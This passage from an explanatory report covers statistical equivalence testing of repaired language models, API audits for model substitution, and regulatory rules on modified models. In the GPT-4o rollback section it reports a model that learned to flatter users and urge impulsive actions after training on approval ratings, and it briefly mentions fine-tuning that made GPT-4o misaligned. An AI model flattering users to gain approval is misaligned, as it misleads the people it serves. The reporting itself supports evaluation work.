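If a tester treated the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the interval ±3.6, so the model would fail at 2 points as well. Kübler and colleagues calculate that in typical comparisons this mistake makes the error look about 2.2 times too large. The inflated error also makes real damage harder to detect.

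With a 1-point margin, the test in the example would need about 3,250 items to pass the repaired model, even if the observed difference were again exactly zero. But a tester can't count on observing zero. If the repaired model had lost 62 items and gained 58, the interval would have reached a loss of 2.2 points, and the model would have failed at the 2-point margin too. If two models are truly equal in accuracy and flip on 12% of items, a test with 1,000 items and a 2-point margin will pass them only about one time in seven.

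*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) therefore plans for an 80% chance of passing. It bases the number of items on how often the two models disagree, since the benchmark's difficulty doesn't matter by itself. The table applies this method to a flip rate of 12%.

| Items needed | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| To pass if the observed difference is exactly zero | 810 | 3,250 |
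| For an 80% chance of passing if the models are equally accurate | 2,600 | 10,300 |
| For an 80% chance of passing if the repaired model is really 0.5 points worse | 3,400 | 29,700 |

Many repairs do a little harm, so the last row is the realistic one for them. As the true loss approaches the margin, the number of items needed grows without limit. Many common benchmarks are too small for a 1-point margin, and a developer who needs that margin has to find more items or a repair that causes fewer flips.

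### "No significant difference" is a different claim

Many developers use a conventional significance test, which looks for evidence that the repaired model is worse. Kübler and colleagues recommend a version that needs only the flips. If the repair did not change overall accuracy, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. If 72 of 120 flips are losses, the repair probably did harm, because a fair coin would come up heads at least 72 times in about 1.8% of runs of 120 tosses.

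A finding of no significant difference doesn't show that a repaired model performs as before. Suppose a developer tests it on 100 items, and it loses 8 and gains 4. If losses and gains were equally likely, a result at least this bad would occur 19% of the time, so the developer reports no significant difference. But the score fell by 4 points, and the 90% interval runs from a loss of 9.7 points to a gain of 1.7, which is compatible with serious damage. Testing on very few items would almost guarantee a finding of "no significant difference", but it would make an equivalence test harder to pass. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* describes TOST, an equivalence test, as shifting the burden of proof in this sense.

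A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. In the experiments of Kübler and colleagues, Llama-3.3 70B lost 0.29 points when it used 8-bit numbers for attention and its stored keys and values. The loss was significant in two of their three tests, but its 90% interval, from about 0.06 to 0.52 points, was well within a 1-point margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, also reports significant differences between the two languages for four models, of up to 4.8 points, within its margin of 10.

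Pooling all the questions into one score can also hide damage, because knowledge edits do most harm near the edited subject. A large loss on 200 related questions can go unnoticed among 10,000 others. Kübler and colleagues add a test that checks each task separately. For each task, it computes how many standard errors the share of losses among the flips lies above one half, and takes the largest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses for all the tasks to see how large that value would be by chance. For a repair, the tester can also set a separate margin for questions close to the fault.

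### Why gains and losses cancel

Cases like the example of 60 losses and 60 gains occur in practice. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with quantized copies on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but with five of the six quantization methods, many answers flipped between right and wrong, up to 13.6%. This count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by another 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tasks.

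Random disturbance harms a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions much less than one would expect, given that each question has several wrong options and only one right one. This is because models are less confident in their wrong answers, so those change more easily. On MMLU, the gap in probability between Llama2-70b's first and second choices averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. After one form of 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

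With the 1,000 items from before, suppose 10% of the 600 right answers change, which gives 60 losses. If 30% of the 400 wrong answers also change and half of those become right, there are 60 gains. Accuracy then stays the same because the losses and gains happen to balance.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that testers should count flips as well as accuracy. They also found that copies with many flips did significantly worse in free-form conversations. Kübler and colleagues object that a simple rerun produces flips too, and that a high count need not mean a worse model. For example, two 8-bit copies of Llama-3.1 8B had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first lost no accuracy while the second lost 0.79 points.

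The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. If a developer wants to know whether the model got worse on average, comparing gains with losses answers this. But locality requires unrelated behaviour to stay the same, and a copy that flips on 8.7% of items, when a rerun flips on 1.3%, clearly behaves differently. For a repair, the reference model's own reruns are a reasonable baseline, although Kübler and colleagues object that there is no principled baseline for flips.

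### Negative flips

In the notation above, b counts the negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides b by all N items, which gives a negative flip rate of 6% in the example. You et al. divide b by the number of items that the old model answered correctly, which gives 60/600, or 10%. Rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

Almost any retraining produces negative flips. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) cites earlier work that found many of them between two models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. *MUSCLE* (2024), which studies updates to language models, finds them more common when an update improves performance only slightly. A repair usually brings a small gain because it targets one fault. *MUSCLE* reports rates above 60% in some cases, though it notes that its scores for written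 summaries are sensitive to small changes, and any slight drop in those scores may count as a flip.

If a new model has too many negative flips, its developer can sometimes reduce them without starting again. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) blend the old and new weights, which moves the new model part of the way back toward the old one. In their tests on classifiers, this reduced negative flips and kept the gain in accuracy. Blending after a repair might also bring back some of the fault, so the developer would have to test for it again.

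### How many trials show that the fault is gone?

For the fault itself, the tester wants a failure rate close to zero. If the repaired model still fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%. So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any long run without failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate 95% upper bound. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%.

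A failure rate of 0.1% can still mean 1,000 failures in a million requests, and the bound assumes that the trials are independent and that future inputs resemble the tested ones. If the tester wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, the 3,000 trials may carry little more information than 30, which would only bound the rate at about 10%. The bound also doesn't cover prompts in another language, or an attacker who searches for the one wording that still triggers the fault. Further training could also bring back a fault that the repair only suppressed, and testing the current weights would not reveal this, however many trials were run.

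### Comparing whole distributions

Scoring answers as right or wrong leaves out most of what users see. A repaired model may still answer correctly but become curt, repeat itself or switch to another language. To catch such changes, testers compare the range of texts each version produces.

A developer who has both sets of weights can run them on the same text and compare their next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Dutta and colleagues recommend this, and on MMLU, ranking their quantized models by divergence gave almost the same order as ranking them by flips. They advise against relying on perplexity alone because it averages over tokens. If a repair makes some tokens more probable and others less so, the changes can cancel, just as flips do.

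A customer usually reaches a model through an API, a connection that may return only text. The customer then has to compare samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, propose using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For one prompt it is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(y, w)]

Here y and y′ are two completions from the reference model P, w and w′ are two from the tested model Q, and E means the average over many such pairs. The kernel k measures how alike two texts are. The first two terms show how alike completions from the same model are, and the last shows how alike completions from different models are. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel and the result is zero. The tester averages this result over all the prompts.

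Their string kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. Suppose the completions are one token long, and the reference model answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "France" 10%, while the repaired model answers "Paris" 60% and "France" 40%. Two completions from the reference model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the repaired model with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

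Real samples give a value slightly off zero even for identical models, so the tester can shuffle the completions between the two piles many times and recalculate the value each time. If hardly any shuffle produces a value as large as the observed one, the models probably differ.

The string kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words at different positions go together. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. They never produce the same text, but the MMD is zero because each position is "yes" half of the time for both. A kernel that compared whole texts would detect this difference, but it would need far more samples, since two long completions almost never match exactly.

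### What the test found

Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried the test on quantized models and on models that put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in their text. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 completions per prompt from each model, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a difference that exists, was 77.4%. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on programming examples, using a small learning rate, and tested it on continuing passages from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half of the time. Fine-tuning on one subject had measurably altered the model's text on another, which the researchers suggest may matter for unlearning and model editing.

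In summer 2024, they then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, offered by nine companies. Eleven produced text that differed from the text produced by both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, and its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

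These results don't show that the eleven endpoints were worse. On a programming benchmark, differences in MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart in MMD but had similar accuracy because both did badly, but in different ways.

### Tests with one request per prompt

A dishonest provider could notice ten identical requests in a row and answer them with the genuine model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one request per prompt. The auditor generates 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the reference model, then scores every answer, including the API's, by how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens its words tend to be. If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local answers, its percentile is 0.37.

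Over many prompts, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the API runs the reference model, and bunch towards 1 if its answers are systematically odder than the reference model's. A standard test measures how far they depart from an even spread. One audit requires 100 requests to the API and 10,000 local answers.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that secretly sent anywhere from none to all of the requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 for a hidden instruction that disables the model's safety training, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit copies in ordinary conversations. For 8-bit copies of two of the three models, it was about 0.05, so the test almost never detected them.

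Zhu and colleagues also compared the rank test with MMD on real providers. MMD flagged one provider's Mistral model every time, while the rank test rarely did. MMD was mostly detecting a missing space at the start of the provider's answers, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged the model only 21% of the time.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses harmless differences of this kind more generally. An honest provider may set its own temperature, discourage repeated words or add a system prompt. These choices all change the text, so an auditor who compares it with the output of one fixed setup will raise false alarms. The preprint also covers a provider that sends only one request in ten to a cheaper model.

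The auditor first scores each answer with

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

where sₜ is how surprising the reference model finds token t, Hₜ is the surprise it would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. A z of 3 means an answer is three standard deviations more surprising than expected. Next, the auditor picks the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, which absorbs a shift that affects all the answers. Then the auditor counts the answers still above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. In one setup the threshold was 7 out of 200. It comes from running the reference model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

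With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When another model answered 10% of the requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In the same comparison, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests never detected the main substitute models when they answered 10% of the requests. That result needs independent confirmation, since the company adapted its rivals' methods itself. The results also depend on the set of legitimate configurations. Without the ones that discourage repetition, the method flagged the model developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time in one setup.

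| Test | Requests to the tested model | What else it needs | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a string kernel | About 250, with 10 per prompt | As many completions from the reference model | Another model, a watermark, most quantization, fine-tuning | 16-bit versus 32-bit numbers |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100, with one per prompt | The reference weights and 10,000 local answers | Hidden instructions, 4-bit copies, fine-tuning | Most 8-bit copies |
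| API-TAIL | 200, with one per prompt | The reference weights and local answers for calibration | Another model that answers a tenth of the requests | Some close relatives of the model |

The last entry could be a problem for anyone who wants to check that a provider has really switched to a repaired model. In the tests by Mei and colleagues, the hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setup the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests. A repaired model may be even closer to the version before the repair. Sending prompts that used to trigger the fault would be a better check.

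### When a detected difference is harmless

All three tests start from the hypothesis that the two models are the same. After a repair that changed any weights, this is almost certainly false, and a sensitive test with enough samples will reject it. Rejecting it shows only that the test was large enough to detect the change. Failing to reject it doesn't show that the models are equivalent, for the same reason as with accuracy.

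A more useful approach is to treat the MMD as a distance and compare it with distances that the developer already accepts. The developer could measure the MMD between the reference model on its normal hardware and on another type of processor, or between the reference model and an 8-bit copy that users have been happy with. The prompts should exclude the fault, because the repair is supposed to change those outputs. If the whole interval for the repaired model lies below the accepted distance, the repair has changed the text on those prompts less than an ordinary change in serving does. If the distance is larger, somebody has to read the answers, because the increase could come from a new opening phrase or a new error.

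### Check that the test can fail

A test that passes every model is uninformative, so the tester needs controls that should pass and controls that should fail. The reference model should pass when compared with itself, using the same margin and number of items. If it fails, the sample is too small or the serving is too unstable to test anything else. Noise of the same size as the repair is also a useful comparison, as in Anand's experiments.

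The tester also needs a model that ought to fail, such as a copy with deliberate damage slightly larger than the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* includes such a control, a design whose loss differs from that of the best other design by 0.033, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The control fails at the margin of 0.03, as it should, but it would have passed as equivalent at the wider margin of 0.05, for which the paper also reports results.

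## What do developers and regulators check before a changed model is used again?

Before releasing a changed model, a developer has to decide which tests it must pass and who can stop the release if it fails one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well on its tests, and withdrew it three days later.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, user feedback and early usage had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous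 version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One added a reward signal (a score that training teaches the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, but calls this an early assessment. Anand found something similar with MEMIT, where five changes to the weights had a far larger effect together than any of them had alone.

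At the time, OpenAI checked a new version in four ways. It scored the model on stored test sets for skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small number of users also tried the model in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions.

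The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some staff testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model based on the test results despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The missing check was a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but neither had led to a test that a new version had to pass.

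The A/B test was a poor substitute because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery could do well on the test because it flattered users.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking a launch based on testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

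Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. Release notes, for example, are public. A published sycophancy score would show that the company runs the test, but not that a bad score stops a launch. To check that, outsiders would need a record of launch decisions, including any case in which testers objected although the metrics looked good.

### Three bugs in the serving of Claude

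A model's behaviour can also get worse without any change to its weights. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving software degraded some of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the bugs in unusual detail.

| | Routing error | Corrupted output | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) |
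| Cause | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | A fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens |
| Effect | Worse answers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
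| Response | Corrected the routing from 4 September | Rolled back the setting on 2 September | Rolled back the code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

The compiler bug emerged from an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in number formats. The model computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits.

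In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4110 in 32 bits, and one step keeps only tokens with at least that probability. Another step supplies the same probability in bf16, which rounds it to 0.4102. The token is now just below the limit, so the first step discards it.

In August the engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault: the shortcut, called approximate top-k, sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, though only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Removing an old workaround therefore needs as much testing as adding a new repair.

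### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its own evaluations did not show the decline. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A stray token in the middle of a solution may not change the final answer, which is all that many benchmarks score. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

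The low rate of errors would also have hidden the first bug. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so even if all of those answers had changed from right to wrong, the average score would have fallen by only 0.8 points. A drop of that size can easily go undetected on a benchmark with 1,000 items.

On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. An evaluation that sends its questions straight to a correctly configured server would not detect a routing error, however many requests it affected. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

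The harm was also uneven, because after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests, while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

### How Anthropic confirmed the fixes

The strongest evidence concerns the compiler bug, which engineers reproduced in a small piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct results on ordinary processors. They then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code as a precaution, so that rollback may have fixed nothing.

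Anthropic rolled back the setting behind the corrupted output and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working from broken software. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that fixes for all known causes were in place on 12 September. The company declared the incident resolved after five days of monitoring.

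A serving change is easier to test than a retrained model in one respect. Because the weights are the same, the outputs should match those from before the change, and any difference beyond normal variation needs an explanation. OpenAI's update, by contrast, was meant to change GPT-4o's answers, so its testers had to decide which changes were acceptable.

### When does a changed system need a new assessment?

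The European Union's AI Act regulates this decision only for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Before selling one, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company can also become a provider by making a "substantial modification" to someone else's system.

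Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that a system changed in this way should count as new and be assessed again. It makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

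Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants, and the system's assessment covers a monthly automatic update on recent applications. Those updates do not make it a new system. The company then finds that the system undervalues applicants with gaps in their employment, and fine-tunes it to fix this. Nobody planned this change, and it could affect accuracy or make the system treat another group unfairly, so the company may need a new assessment even though it meant to improve the system. If a customer starts using the rankings to choose whom to dismiss, the system's purpose has changed, even if its weights stay the same.

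It is difficult to decide how much a change must affect compliance to count as a substantial modification. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* criticises the definition as vague. *Modification Threshold Framework*, a software vendor's guide, notes that the law gives no number and recommends that companies set their own. One trigger it suggests is a change of more than 0.03 in AUC-ROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. This is a sensible first filter, but 0.03 has no legal force, and the overall AUC-ROC can stay steady while one group of applicants gets worse results.

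In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification, according to the think tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026). The rules for high-risk systems will also apply later than first planned. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law that postponed the rules took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. At the end of 2026, the test for substantial modification is therefore law, but the duties that depend on it do not yet apply.

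### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek authorisation for planned changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with their application to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make each listed change without another submission.

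Suppose a device detects bleeding on brain scans, and its plan allows the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker must test the retrained version on 1,000 stored scans that show bleeding, and the 90% confidence interval for the change in detection rate must rule out a loss of 2 percentage points or more. The old version detects the bleeding in 920 scans. The new one detects 35 cases that the old one missed and misses 30 that the old one detected, for a total of 925. The interval runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.8, so the new version passes. A real plan would also limit false alarms, and could limit the number of newly missed cases.

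Suppose doctors find that the device often misses bleeding in children. The plan covers new scanners, not a new group of patients, so the maker can't use it to approve the repair. The ordinary rules apply and may require a new submission. Advance approval has this weakness for repairs in general, because people seldom foresee the faults they will have to fix. A maker could list a broader kind of change, such as retraining for any group on which accuracy is low, but the FDA would then have to judge the tests without knowing exactly what they will be used for.

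Choosing the tests in advance would still have helped in a case like GPT-4o's. A written rule could have settled what to do when testers objected to a version that users liked. But the sycophancy test would have been missing anyway unless somebody had thought to include it.

The FDA first issued its guidance on predetermined change control plans in final form in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The National Law Review dates the later final version to 18 August 2025. The guidance contains recommendations, but the plan the FDA authorises for a device determines which changes its maker can introduce.

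### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, which can do a wide range of tasks. Providers must document how they trained the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These rules do not require providers to get approval before each release.

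The law does not specify when somebody who modifies another company's model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training, as an indication of such a change. The modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

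Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. A common estimate for a transformer is 6 FLOP per weight per training token. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would use about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another company might then repair the model by fine-tuning all its weights on 100 million tokens.

| | Compute in FLOP | Equivalent training tokens |
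|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 15 trillion |
| Threshold of one third | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| Threshold if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| The repair | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 100 million |

The repair uses one fifty-thousandth of the compute that would make the company a provider. The threshold in the third row is a third of 10²³ FLOP, because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose from 10²³ FLOP. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold would be a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. In this example, the threshold is about 63 times lower for a company that doesn't know the original model's training compute, but the repair is still far below it.

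The compute threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission considers everything the provider does to a model after its main training run starts to be part of the same model's lifecycle. By this reasoning, the sycophantic GPT-4o and the version OpenAI restored were the same model, even though they behaved differently.

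The original provider must still keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life. A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the additional safety duties and must notify the Commission.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it is harder to tell who modified the model, because the customer supplies the examples but the original provider may keep control of the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and regards control of the weights as an important factor.

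The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on them and can impose fines from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission had begun to use its powers by late 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. These incidents are more recent than the GPT-4o rollback, but the Commission could ask similar questions to establish whether a company has kept promises like the ones OpenAI made in 2025.

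### Is training compute a good measure of changed behaviour?

Compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before starting work and so know which duties will apply. Test scores are available only after the modification and vary between runs, and companies could argue about which tests to use. The European Commission is also concerned about the burden on small companies, many of which could not afford a broad evaluation of every model they adapt.

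A relative threshold also makes sense for models of different sizes. Training on the same text takes more compute in a larger model, so the same adaptation could exceed a fixed limit in a large model but not in a small one. A modification that uses a third of the original compute probably also uses a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright duties even if the model's behaviour hardly changes.

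A small modification can greatly change how a model treats users without coming near the threshold. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned. If each example had 500 tokens, the total was 3 million, less than a millionth of the 5 trillion needed to reach the threshold for the model in the table. The repair with secure code was even smaller, and it also greatly changed how the model treated users.

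Training compute is even less suited to measuring changes in how a model is served, because those changes use none. Anthropic's three bugs would all have counted as zero, and so would a new system prompt with an instruction to flatter people.

The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and that few current modifications may reach its one-third compute threshold. It expects more to do so as companies use more compute to modify models, and may later take benchmarks into account. The threshold is also only an indication that a change is significant, so a smaller but dangerous modification could still count as significant. However, the Commission's FAQ presents the threshold as the condition for becoming a provider.

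Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which companies must write documentation, but a poor way to detect changed behaviour. A better trigger for new safety tests would be a difference between the modified model's answers and the original's on a fixed set of prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin made this comparison for commercial endpoints at less than a dollar per audit, so even a small company could afford it. Somebody would still have to judge whether a difference was harmful, and a set of prompts in which no user sought approval could have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy too.

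## Is the repaired model still the same model?

The European Commission's guidelines imply that the sycophantic GPT-4o and the version OpenAI restored were the same model, although a user who compared their answers might well have called them different models. The two views need not conflict on any fact, because "the same" has two meanings.

### One thing, or two things exactly alike

Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two new coins may be qualitatively identical, but they are still two coins. Numerical identity can survive great change, as when a girl of six becomes a woman of sixty and is still the same person. John Locke drew the distinction in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter first published in 1694. He wrote that a thing we see in one place cannot be the same thing as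 another that exists elsewhere at the same moment, however alike the two may be.

Equivalence tests measure only how similar two models are. A perfect match between a repaired model and its reference model would not show that they are one and the same model, since two copies running on separate servers would also match perfectly.

It is also unclear what counts as one model. Weights are a list of numbers, and a list can exist in many places at once, like the text of a novel. If a company runs the same weights on a thousand servers, we could count one model, as we count *Middlemarch* as one novel, or a thousand, as we would count copies of the book in a warehouse. People who talk about GPT-4o usually mean the weights rather than a particular copy of them.

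### Four criteria

Under the strictest criterion, a model remains the same only while its weights do. The weights and architecture fix what the model computes, and a checksum program can easily compare them. But changing a single digit would make it a different model, so nobody could repair a model's weights and still have the same model. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) raises the same objection to the general rule that an artefact remains the same only while its physical make-up does, since only things that never change could then persist.

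Another criterion is continuous history, which is roughly the one we apply to people. Locke held that a man stays the same through "participation of the same continued life" even as the matter in his body changes, in a passage quoted in the course notes *John Lock*. On this view, a model remains the same through any number of repairs, and a developer can document this with a log of changes. But the criterion doesn't limit how much a model can change. If a developer retrained a medical chatbot in small steps until it could only write poems, its history would still be unbroken.

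One could look instead at the model's function, meaning what it is for. This explains why a clock survives the replacement of a spring, and why a hospital that updates its fracture detector doesn't think it has bought a new one. But two rival companies' fracture detectors also have the same function, and nobody thinks they are the same system. A stricter reading takes "function" in the mathematical sense, as the exact output for every input. Then the two detectors differ, but every successful repair also produces a different model, because it changes at least the faulty output.

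Ferrario's criterion lies between these two readings. It requires the repaired model to have the same function, the same commitments about how it should perform, and a compatible level of success in keeping them. This reflects what users rely on, but somebody has to choose the commitments and the levels, and that choice can determine whether the repaired model counts as the same.

### The theory behind Ferrario's criterion

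A criterion of identity applies to a particular kind of thing. Two sets are the same set exactly when they have the same members, but this criterion doesn't apply to cats. For every kind of thing, identity must be transitive, meaning that if x is the same as y, and y is the same as z, then x is the same as z.

Many philosophers have doubted that artefacts form real kinds. Natural laws govern how a mammoth comes to exist, lives and dies, and they help determine what counts as one mammoth. A chair has only the purpose people gave it, which does not determine what it is made of or whether it is still a chair when it is folded up and nobody can sit on it. E. J. Lowe thought complex machines have a better claim than chairs to form real kinds, because engineering principles govern how the parts of a clock work together, much as biology governs the parts of an animal.

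In 2009 Carrara and Vermaas developed a similar idea into a theory called function+. Artefacts with the same function belong to the same kind. To be the same artefact within that kind, they must also share an operational principle (the way their parts combine to achieve the purpose) and a normal configuration (the arrangement that engineers commonly agree best embodies the principle). Aeroplanes and rockets both fly, so they can belong to one kind, but they are different artefacts because they fly on different principles.

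Ferrario found that AI systems don't fit this theory as it stands. What counts as working correctly depends on where people use the system, and for most AI systems engineers have no agreed best arrangement of parts. He therefore uses trustworthiness instead. The designers commit the system to certain properties, such as accuracy above 90%, or a false positive rate of at most 7.5% in every demographic group. He calls each commitment a contract and the whole collection a trustworthiness profile. A function τ then combines the system's performance on all its contracts into one level. In his simplest example accuracy is the only contract:

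- τ = 1 if accuracy is at least 90%
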